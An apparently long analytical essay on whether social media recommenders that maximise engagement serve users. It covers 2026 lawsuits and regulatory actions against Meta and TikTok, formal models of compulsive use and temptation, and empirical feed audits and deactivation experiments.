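In 2026 American courts began to decide whether companies were liable for the effects of designs like these on young people. New Mexico's case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had two phases (New Mexico Courts, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). In the first, a jury found on 24 March that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million (PPC Land). The jury decided that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and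 had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on the two platforms.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. The New Mexico Department of Justice argued that features built to maximise engagement had foreseeably harmed children and did not benefit users. On 6 August, Biedscheid ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. In the ruling, quoted by Tech Policy Press, he called Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in New Mexico. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that he compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution.

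Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day. These orders apply only in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal. The blogger rawveg (2026) points out in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* that paragraph 173 of the judgment refuses any relief concerning "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". So the court held Meta responsible for the harm its platforms did but left it free to keep the same ranking objective.

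One day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The award came to $6 million. In June, the judge refused Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* report. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press.

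Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising time spent. Reuters reported that at the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that the company used to have such goals but had since changed its approach. The emails show that he once made time spent an explicit target, but they can't show what Meta maximised in later years. A company that drops a time target may still rank posts by signals that closely track time.

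### The Oakland trial and its settlement

A larger case went to trial on 18 August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers and misled the public about the risks. They also accused it of illegally collecting data from children under 13. Four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, argued their claims first. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just begun to testify when the parties settled on 26 August (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Law360 reports that the judge approved the deal the same day.

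The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, which is about 8.5% of its 2025 revenue. The payments are spread over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Florida refused to join because its attorney general considered the terms too weak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the attorney general calling the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm.

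The terms mostly restrict how long teenagers can use the apps and when:

- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- By default, Meta will not send them notifications at night or during the school day.
- Meta may not show them how many likes or reactions a post has.
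- They can choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.

A time limit caps how much viewing Meta can get from each teenager, but it doesn't affect which post comes first during those two hours. Only the last term offers a different way of ranking, and teenagers have to choose it and may not like it. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, Larry Magid, an online-safety campaigner who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, told Sataua (2026) that he tried Facebook's chronological feed, found it boring and went back to the algorithm. Meta pays Magid's nonprofit for its advisory work, but Magid still thinks Meta should recommend less aggressively and give more weight to the friends, communities and interests that people have actively chosen.

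Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the states' allegations were true. Other cases have continued. According to CBS News, lawyers began selecting a jury in October 2026 for a trial against Meta and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, in which the plaintiffs also object to features such as endless scrolling.

### European action on addictive design

European regulators have come closer to challenging the recommender itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so regulators don't have to trace one person's illness to one product, as the Los Angeles plaintiff had to. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said the law makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users".

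In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke this law. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission objected that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" users with new videos, which could put them on "autopilot". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". It could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and *EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $12 billion.

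A third preliminary finding, on 6 November, concerned what TikTok recommends as well as how it presents videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed shows. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, because a vulnerable person's viewing may be a symptom of distress, and the system treats it as a request for more. A defender of engagement would say the same mechanism respects users' choices, since someone who watches chess gets more chess. All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them before any final decision.

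### Is ranking an editorial choice?

Critics of the verdicts argue that a feed is a form of editing. A newspaper chooses its front page partly to sell copies, and American courts do not usually make it compensate readers who buy too many papers. On this view, juries that punish a platform for an engaging feed are punishing it for selecting and arranging speech. Section 230, a 1996 American law, also shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The critics doubt that a platform's design can be separated from its content. They argue that endless scroll would not keep anyone awake if the feed were empty, so at least part of the harm must come from the posts.

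The plaintiffs answer that they are suing over a product's features, such as autoplay and notifications, which work the same way whatever the videos contain. Biedscheid accepted this, holding that New Mexico's claim concerned Meta's designs and not other people's content. The argument is strongest for a notification that wakes a child at two in the morning and weaker for ranking, which means choosing some posts over others. That may help explain why remedies have mostly avoided ranking.

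The editorial defence is also hard to reconcile with claims of neutrality. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in constitutionally protected expression when it curates posts according to its own content standards. The court left open whether this also covers feeds that respond only to what users do. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. Its constitutional case is stronger if its feeds express its own judgements, so a company making such a case weakens it by saying that its ranking merely follows users' behaviour. The company can consistently say that its rules on hate speech are editorial while the rest of its ranking formula follows users' behaviour, but it then concedes that the feed as a whole is not neutral.

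Critics also say the verdicts rest on disputed science, because researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers on average. The plaintiffs can reply that an average doesn't settle an individual case. Alcohol ruins some lives even if most drinkers are fine, and the Los Angeles jury had to decide only one woman's case. This reply works less well for New Mexico, where the size of the typical effect mattered because the claim was about young people across the state.

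Neither jury had to decide whether engagement is a neutral objective. In an American civil case, a jury generally decides whether it is more likely than not that the company broke a legal duty and caused harm. A finding of harm supports the claim that a design is value-laden by effect, at least for the people concerned. But a verdict covers many features together, along with what the company told the public, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the ranking objective. A verdict for Meta wouldn't have shown that its metrics were neutral, since a product can favour some ways of living without injuring anyone or breaking any law.

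The documents are more reliable than the verdicts as evidence of whether companies made value judgements. A jury may be wrong about what caused a teenager's depression, and an appeal court may overturn its award, but Facebook still counted an angry reaction as five likes and later decided to count it as none.

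## When does more engagement mean a better-off user?

The companies in those cases had commercial reasons for wanting people's attention, but engagement can also mislead a company that wants only to make its users better off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models such a company mathematically. The company can observe only what people do, so it takes longer visits as a sign of happier users.

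Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, although an empty bowl looks the same in both cases.

### A model of one visit

In the model, a user sees a stream of items, such as videos, one after another. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a considered self, which thinks ahead and has other things to do. Kleinberg and colleagues call them "system 1" and "system 2". Four numbers describe a visit:

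- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance, after each item, that impulse carries the user on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

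A visit has two phases. In the first, the considered self wants to be there and gains v − W from each item. If q is 0.8, it has a one-in-five chance of being satisfied after each item, so this phase lasts five items on average, or 1/(1 − q). In the second phase the considered self has had enough and gets nothing from further items, but the user can't leave until an item fails to trigger the impulse. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives:

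expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means what the considered self gains from the visit compared with spending the time elsewhere. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the company makes its content steadily more compulsive.

| p | Items the user wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
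| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If p rises above 5/6, the average visit leaves the user worse off than not visiting. In the model, the considered self knows how visits turn out on average and decides whether to open the app at all, so at that point the user quits. The company sees sessions double in length and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. They compare the sudden quitting to that of people who go "cold turkey" and announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

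In the model, nobody is worse off on average for having the app, because anyone who would be stays away. This favours the company, since real people may underestimate how long they will stay, which can leave them worse off than without the app. They may also start watching without deciding to, for instance when a friend sends them a video through another service. The model also assumes that people's tastes are fixed and that they can only stay or leave, whereas *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies users who steer the algorithm by engaging less.

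### Why session data can't settle the matter

Now suppose the company improves its content, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 while p stays at zero. Sessions again double from five items to ten, but this time utility also doubles, from 5 to 10. An A/B test would show the same increase in engagement for this change as for raising p to 5/6, which leaves the user with zero utility.

Looking at the full distribution of session lengths instead of the average doesn't help, because p and q affect length in exactly the same way. Suppose two products both have items worth 4 each, with W still at 1. In the first, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, and users watch six items on average and gain 14. In the second, q is 0.5 and p is 0.8, and the distribution of session lengths is the same, but users gain only 2.

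Making content more compulsive isn't always bad for the user, because gripping content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose v rises with p, with v = 2 + 0.8p. Utility then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, falls to 4.2 when p reaches 0.8, and reaches zero at about 0.9. Session length rises throughout. A company that follows engagement would therefore benefit its users at first and then harm them, and its session data would not show when that changed.

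Engagement is a good guide to user welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The only way to make sessions much longer is then to offer more of what the considered self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues put an upper limit on how much a user can lose from engagement maximisation in this case. If p never exceeds 0.05, every item is worth between 1.95 and 2.05, and the best session for the user lasts five items, the loss is at most about 0.6 out of a utility of about 5.

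The second condition matters even for people with perfect self-control, because a company can lengthen sessions by making people take longer to get what they came for. If it stretches a tutorial so that viewers need ten items worth 1.2 each instead of five worth 2 each, engagement doubles but utility drops from 5 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Goodrow's bow-tie videos illustrate the same problem, and Kleinberg and colleagues thank him for his feedback on their work.

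Data on how many people visit can help. Suppose the value of people's time elsewhere, W, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, while v is 2 and q is 0.8. When p is zero, everybody visits and watches five items. When p is 0.8, visitors watch nine items, but only 41% of people visit, so the average across everybody falls to 3.7. A company that looked only at its visitors would think it was succeeding. So the company leaders Cunningham describes have a reason to prefer retention to engagement even if they care only about users. But retention is a crude measure of welfare, because a person who gains 1 from each visit comes back just as a person who gains 5 does.

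Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how long they meant to stay. In the example with p at 0.8, people would say they meant to view five items, but the log would show nine. The company could also suggest a break during a session. If many people leave as soon as the suggestion appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. Minimising regret would still be a poor goal, because people who never open the app have no regret about using it.

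### Temptation and the alternatives

Kleinberg and colleagues model how long people stay, whereas Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model what people pick. One of the three once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

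Anwar and colleagues model each item as having two qualities for a given person. Enrichment is what the person genuinely wants to get out of it, and temptation is its immediate pull. People choose whatever scores highest on a weighted mix of the two. They can always choose something outside the platform, which may be better or worse for them than anything on it. The researchers also assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing one, because rating involves more reflection. Under this assumption, a company can estimate the two qualities separately by comparing ratings with choices.

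In an invented example, a platform recommends one video to a person who gives enrichment a weight of 25% and temptation 75% when choosing. The alternative to watching is either online gambling (enrichment 0, temptation 7, score 5.25) or revising for an exam (enrichment 9, temptation 3, score 4.5).

| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | If the alternative is gambling | If the alternative is revision |
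|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | Gambles, gets 0 | Revises, gets 9 |
| Popular science | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | Watches, gets 5 | Watches, gets 5 |
| Cats | 1 | 9 | 7 | Watches, gets 1 | Watches, gets 1 |

A system that ranks by clicks would recommend the cat video to both the gambler and the student. A system that ranks by ratings would recommend the lecture. The lecture is best for the student, because the student won't watch it, but it would send the gambler back to gambling. The popular science video is best for the gambler because it is tempting enough to compete with gambling.

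Anwar and colleagues prove that this approach is optimal in general. In each round, the platform should recommend the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment from whatever the person ends up doing, on or off the platform. The proof assumes that the platform knows how enriching and tempting everything is, and is unsure only of which alternative the person has at that moment.

Extra recommendations can also do harm in this model. The gambler gets 5 if the platform shows only the science video, but if it adds the cat video, the gambler picks that and gets 1. Without temptation, an extra option could never hurt, because people could ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about screens that offer several videos at once. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering an impulse, at least one in a set of ten will do so 65% of the time. The number of options that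 maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it is lower.

In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the method that Anwar and colleagues propose beat both ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings. Although the model is built around temptation, ranking by clicks, a measure of engagement, beat ranking by ratings when the platform's items were generally better for people than the alternatives, because it kept people away from something worse.

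Anwar and colleagues also tested the method on random samples of users and films from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. The ratings were real, but the data didn't record which films people had been choosing between, so the researchers simulated the choices using their own model. The test shows that the method works if the model is right, but not that real viewers behave as the model assumes. They think the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than Instagram or X, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

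Sometimes users are better off when a system recommends nothing. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated a system that recommends outings, where a poor suggestion wastes a journey. When the system withheld suggestions that might leave people worse off, it harmed about 30% fewer simulated travellers than a standard recommender did.

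### Losses without temptation

Engagement can be a poor guide to whether users are better off, even if they always choose what is best for them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model users who have no inner conflict, but a click still shows only that a person preferred an item, not by how much.

In each round, the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or does something else. A popular item is worth 1 on average to everybody, and doing something else is worth 0. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, averaging zero across all users. If one user in a hundred is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to that person. Random variation makes each choice a little unpredictable.

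If the platform shows only popular items, people pick one 84% of the time. Finding a fan of niche items can raise that person's engagement only from 84% to 100%, even though the value they get rises from about 2 to about 99. To find the fans, the platform has to show niche items to everybody, and a non-fan who sees one popular and one niche item picks something only 76% of the time. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show a niche item, even if it gives future engagement a lot of weight.

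The comparison policy starts by showing one item of each kind and returns to popular items if the user's choices suggest they aren't a fan. The results depend on how much weight the platform gives each round relative to the previous one.

| Weight on the next round | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
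| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform could make its users much better off on average by giving up almost no engagement. But a company that launches only changes that raise engagement would reject a policy that did this.

All of the gain goes to the fans, while everybody else loses slightly during the trial period. The size of the gain comes largely from the model's assumption that rarer fans are proportionally keener, which keeps the average gain large however rare they are. If only one user in a thousand is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that person. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and a platform that didn't know users' tastes in advance. The pattern held when only a few people liked niche items much. The maker of slow documentaries could therefore lose out under engagement ranking even if every viewer had perfect self-control.

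### Is the considered self the real one?

The other two models depend on a decision about which self's preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat the considered self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Anwar and colleagues allow enrichment to mean whatever users genuinely want, and describe the decision as choosing which self to serve. They deny that their recommender is paternalistic, and suggest letting new users choose between it and one based on engagement. They predict that everybody would choose theirs. But someone calmly setting up an account is likely to be in a reflective mood, and might choose differently late at night.

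Economists often assume that people have consistent preferences underneath their inconsistent choices, and try to work out what those preferences are. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no good reason to believe such an agent exists.

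One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already had a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for the value to depend on how the question is put, but we can't tell from this which figure is the mistake. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for the following week. They picked unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier. Their preferences changed with the time of day, and it isn't obvious that the earlier choice was the true one.

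Infante and colleagues then imagine a man called Joe in a cafeteria, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who made the cafeteria example famous, would judge Joe's interests by what he would choose with full information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. This improved Joe, whom Infante and colleagues call "SuperReasoner", knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But he may not be able to work out by reasoning how to weigh pleasure against health. If he can't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, just as Joe does.

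Treating the considered self as the rational agent doesn't help. In two-system theories of psychology, the slow, reflective system evolved later, and Infante and colleagues suggest that its main function may be to support the fast one on difficult problems. There is no particular reason to expect the slow system to have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

They accept that two-self models may suit some cases, such as a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Some social media use looks like this. Someone who has deleted an app three times and reinstalled it each time has given much better evidence of which preference they would like to act on than someone who watches cat videos instead of a lecture one evening.

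The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the search for underlying preferences. His example is a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets each one. Her own attitudes support the conclusion that she would be better off without the binges, and Hausman thinks we can say so without imagining a second person inside her. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply to him and concede that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Hausman's argument is convincing when a person's attitudes mostly agree, but it doesn't help with Joe, who has no settled view about cake and fruit.

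In the worked example, when p is 0.8, the user watches four items that the considered self did not want, and their value in the model is zero. If the pleasure they give is real and worth 1 an item, it exactly makes up for the time the user spends on them, and utility is 5 instead of 1. If it is worth 1.5 an item, utility is 7, and the more compulsive product is better for the user than the one with no compulsion. Session lengths are the same in every case, so the conclusion that engagement harms this user depends on a judgement about what impulsive pleasure is worth.

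Dropping the considered self's authority doesn't make engagement a good measure of users' welfare, though. If people have no settled preference between cake and fruit, the cafeteria manager can't simply give them what they want, because what they want depends on where the manager puts the cake. Likewise, what users want from a feed depends on what the company puts at the top. A company that follows clicks is therefore counting choices made in a setting it designed, and it has no better claim to have found users' real preferences than a company that follows surveys. Besbes and colleagues' result also still holds, because it treats each user as having only one self.

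Sugden proposes giving up the search for true preferences. As Collins explains in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, where the test of an arrangement is whether each person affected could agree to it. For a feed, that would mean focusing less on how much utility a ranking produces and more on what choices people have, such as whether they can turn off autoplay or pick a different ranking. But somebody would still have to choose the default feed, which many people never change.

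## Do clicks and time spent track what users value and how they fare?

Kleinberg and the other modellers proved that engagement can rise while users become worse off, but their models don't measure how often this happens on real products. Some researchers look for evidence by asking people whether they wanted the particular posts a system showed them. Others pay people to leave an app or use it less, then ask how they feel. The results can differ, since someone may enjoy every video in a feed and still wish they had gone to bed earlier.

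### What does a click predict?

A click shows that a headline or picture attracted someone, but it is a weak guide to what they do next. Jannach and Jugovac describe stricter measures that some companies have used. YouTube used "long CTRs", which count a click on a recommended video only if the person then watches a certain fraction of it. Netflix tracks how often people play a film or series after choosing it from the recommendations. These measures would be unnecessary if people nearly always watched what they clicked on.

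Clicks are an unreliable guide to purchases too. In one test at eBay, a new ranking method raised click-through rate by only about 3% but revenue by 6%. At an online DVD retailer, recommendations based on what other customers had bought raised sales by 35% compared with showing no recommendations. Recommendations based on what other customers had looked at produced a much smaller rise, which could have been due to chance.

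Readers can also click on an item because of its subject, whatever its value to them. Google's personalised news recommendations drew 38% more clicks on average than a list of the most popular stories, but the popular list sometimes drew more on days with gripping celebrity news. Readers may have been only briefly curious about the celebrity stories.

Buying a product or finishing a film is still only behaviour, and people can regret either. Most of the field tests that Jannach and Jugovac review report clicks, adoption or sales. These tests show that clicks are an incomplete measure of what users value, but not how much clicks differ from satisfaction. Measuring that difference requires asking people how satisfied they were with individual items.

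### An audit of Twitter's feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed to form the chronological feed.

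Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Because everyone rated both of their own feeds, differences between people can't explain the results.

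Milli and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.24 standard deviations moves a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, and an increase of 0.47 to about the 68th.

| Readers' rating | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
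| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 |
| Feeling towards the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Feeling towards the reader's own side | +0.08 |
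| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The engagement feed left people happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that it would increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because companies test their algorithms for retention and people presumably return to what makes them feel good. Anger rose most in political tweets, by 0.75 standard deviations in what authors expressed and 0.37 in what readers felt.

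The last two rows are the most relevant to whether engagement tracks what people value. Users' answers indicate that the algorithm makes the feed as a whole very slightly better and the political part worse. If time spent measured what people want, the algorithm would be giving them more of it, because Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time with the engagement feed than with the chronological one.

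Defenders of engagement can fairly cite the overall figure, which directly tests the deference argument and narrowly supports it. Someone who uses Twitter for chess and cookery may be well served by a system that learns from clicks. But the gain over sorting by time is small for a system built to find what each person will respond to. For politics, the argument fails by its own standard, because people say they would rather have had the tweets that the algorithm left out.

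The drop in feeling towards the opposing side is a sign of affective polarisation, which means disliking the other party's supporters, not only disagreeing with them about policy. Milli and colleagues measured these feelings immediately after each tweet, and the effect may fade. An experiment that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

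The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, with 53% of participants under 35 compared with 33% in a 2020 national survey. The algorithm could also recommend tweets from strangers, whereas the chronological feed showed only tweets from accounts that people followed. Participants may therefore have disliked some political tweets because they disliked strangers' politics.

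An audit also tests a whole algorithm, and engagement may not explain everything it does. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data by account. In a politically balanced subset of 376 participants, the account of Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. The algorithm also made right-leaning accounts more visible, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and whether it was verified. Accounts with more agitating posts tended to be more visible whatever their politics, as one would expect from engagement ranking.

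### A feed built from what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. Each person had rated about twenty tweets, and the researchers scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement feed, both in what the tweets' authors expressed and in what readers felt. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the opposing side as the engagement feed. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how people felt about the two sides.

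When people choose deliberately, they seem to choose a calmer feed with more content they agree with. This fits poorly with the view that impulse makes feeds partisan and that reflection would correct this. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook in which ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, unlike some other kinds of favouritism.

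The small pool of tweets may partly explain the result. Engagement ranking had selected about half of the twenty, so a reader who would have welcomed a civil tweet from the other side may not have had one to pick. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side. This version combines what users said they wanted with the designers' own judgement that hostility is bad. It supplements users' preferences, in Phillips-Brown's sense, because it decides only between tweets that a reader rated equally.

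### Likes, replies and values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest that replies are part of the reason a system that learns from people's behaviour would show them politics they don't want. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A language model labelled posts for 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as caring, tradition and societal security. The researchers then compared these labels with the values each person reported holding.

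They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated with people's own values at 0.302. The values the algorithm promoted when it chose among those posts correlated at −0.150. All the posts came from followed accounts, so strangers' posts can't explain this result, though they might explain the Twitter audit's. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

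People's likes and reposts generally matched their values. Their replies matched much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.070). People often reply to argue. Twitter's published formula weighted the probability of a reply 27 times as heavily as the probability of a like, so an algorithm of this kind could treat an argument as a strong sign that the person wants similar posts. It would then show them more posts to argue with, and their further replies would confirm the prediction that they would reply.

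Epstein and colleagues have not shown that this loop causes the mismatch. They had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65. People's values also differ from what they want to see in a feed. Someone who cares most about looking after family may open X for news about crime, and a feed full of crime would suit them well. Milli and colleagues asked people about particular tweets, and the answers are better evidence of what people want to see.

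Even so, if likes match people's values better than replies do, the weights an engagement score gives to each affect how closely it tracks what people value.

### What happens when people leave

People can like the posts in their feed and still be worse off for using it, for instance because they sleep less. Researchers have studied this by paying people to stop using an app. Quitting removes friends' photos, groups, notifications and adverts along with the ranking. As Stray and colleagues point out, the effects of social media depend on many design decisions besides which posts the recommender selects. These experiments can test whether time spent is a good proxy for wellbeing, but they can't isolate the effect of the ranking.

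The largest experiment is by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. Before the 2020 US election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They randomly chose about a quarter of them and offered each $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away. All participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks.

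Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th, which is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

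People who left Facebook felt slightly better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if minutes on Facebook were a good proxy for wellbeing. But they moved most of that time to other apps. They used Facebook for 37 fewer minutes a day, while their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram did not significantly reduce their total app time. The experiment therefore mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with other phone apps, and the change would hardly have shown up in a metric of total screen time.

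The effects did not differ significantly between heavy and light users, so time spent didn't predict who would benefit either. Neither a company nor its critics can therefore assume that the heaviest users gain the most from its product or suffer the most from it.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and every participant was willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. People who depend on Facebook to run a business or keep in touch with distant relatives probably asked for more or ignored the invitation. Meta staff were among the researchers, but the independent academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

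People asked to report their mood over the past four weeks may misremember it. Researchers can reduce this problem with experience sampling, repeatedly asking people how they feel at that moment. In an earlier experiment, in which people left Facebook for four weeks, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues texted them to ask about happiness, current emotion and loneliness. The experiment's overall index of wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, close to the result of the larger study.

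Experience sampling can also show how much people differ. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues questioned 63 teenagers six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling, 46% tended to feel better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different. An average effect close to zero would therefore be compatible with harm to one teenager in ten. But this was not an experiment, so something else may have affected both the teenagers' scrolling and their mood.

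### How much of the time do people want to spend?

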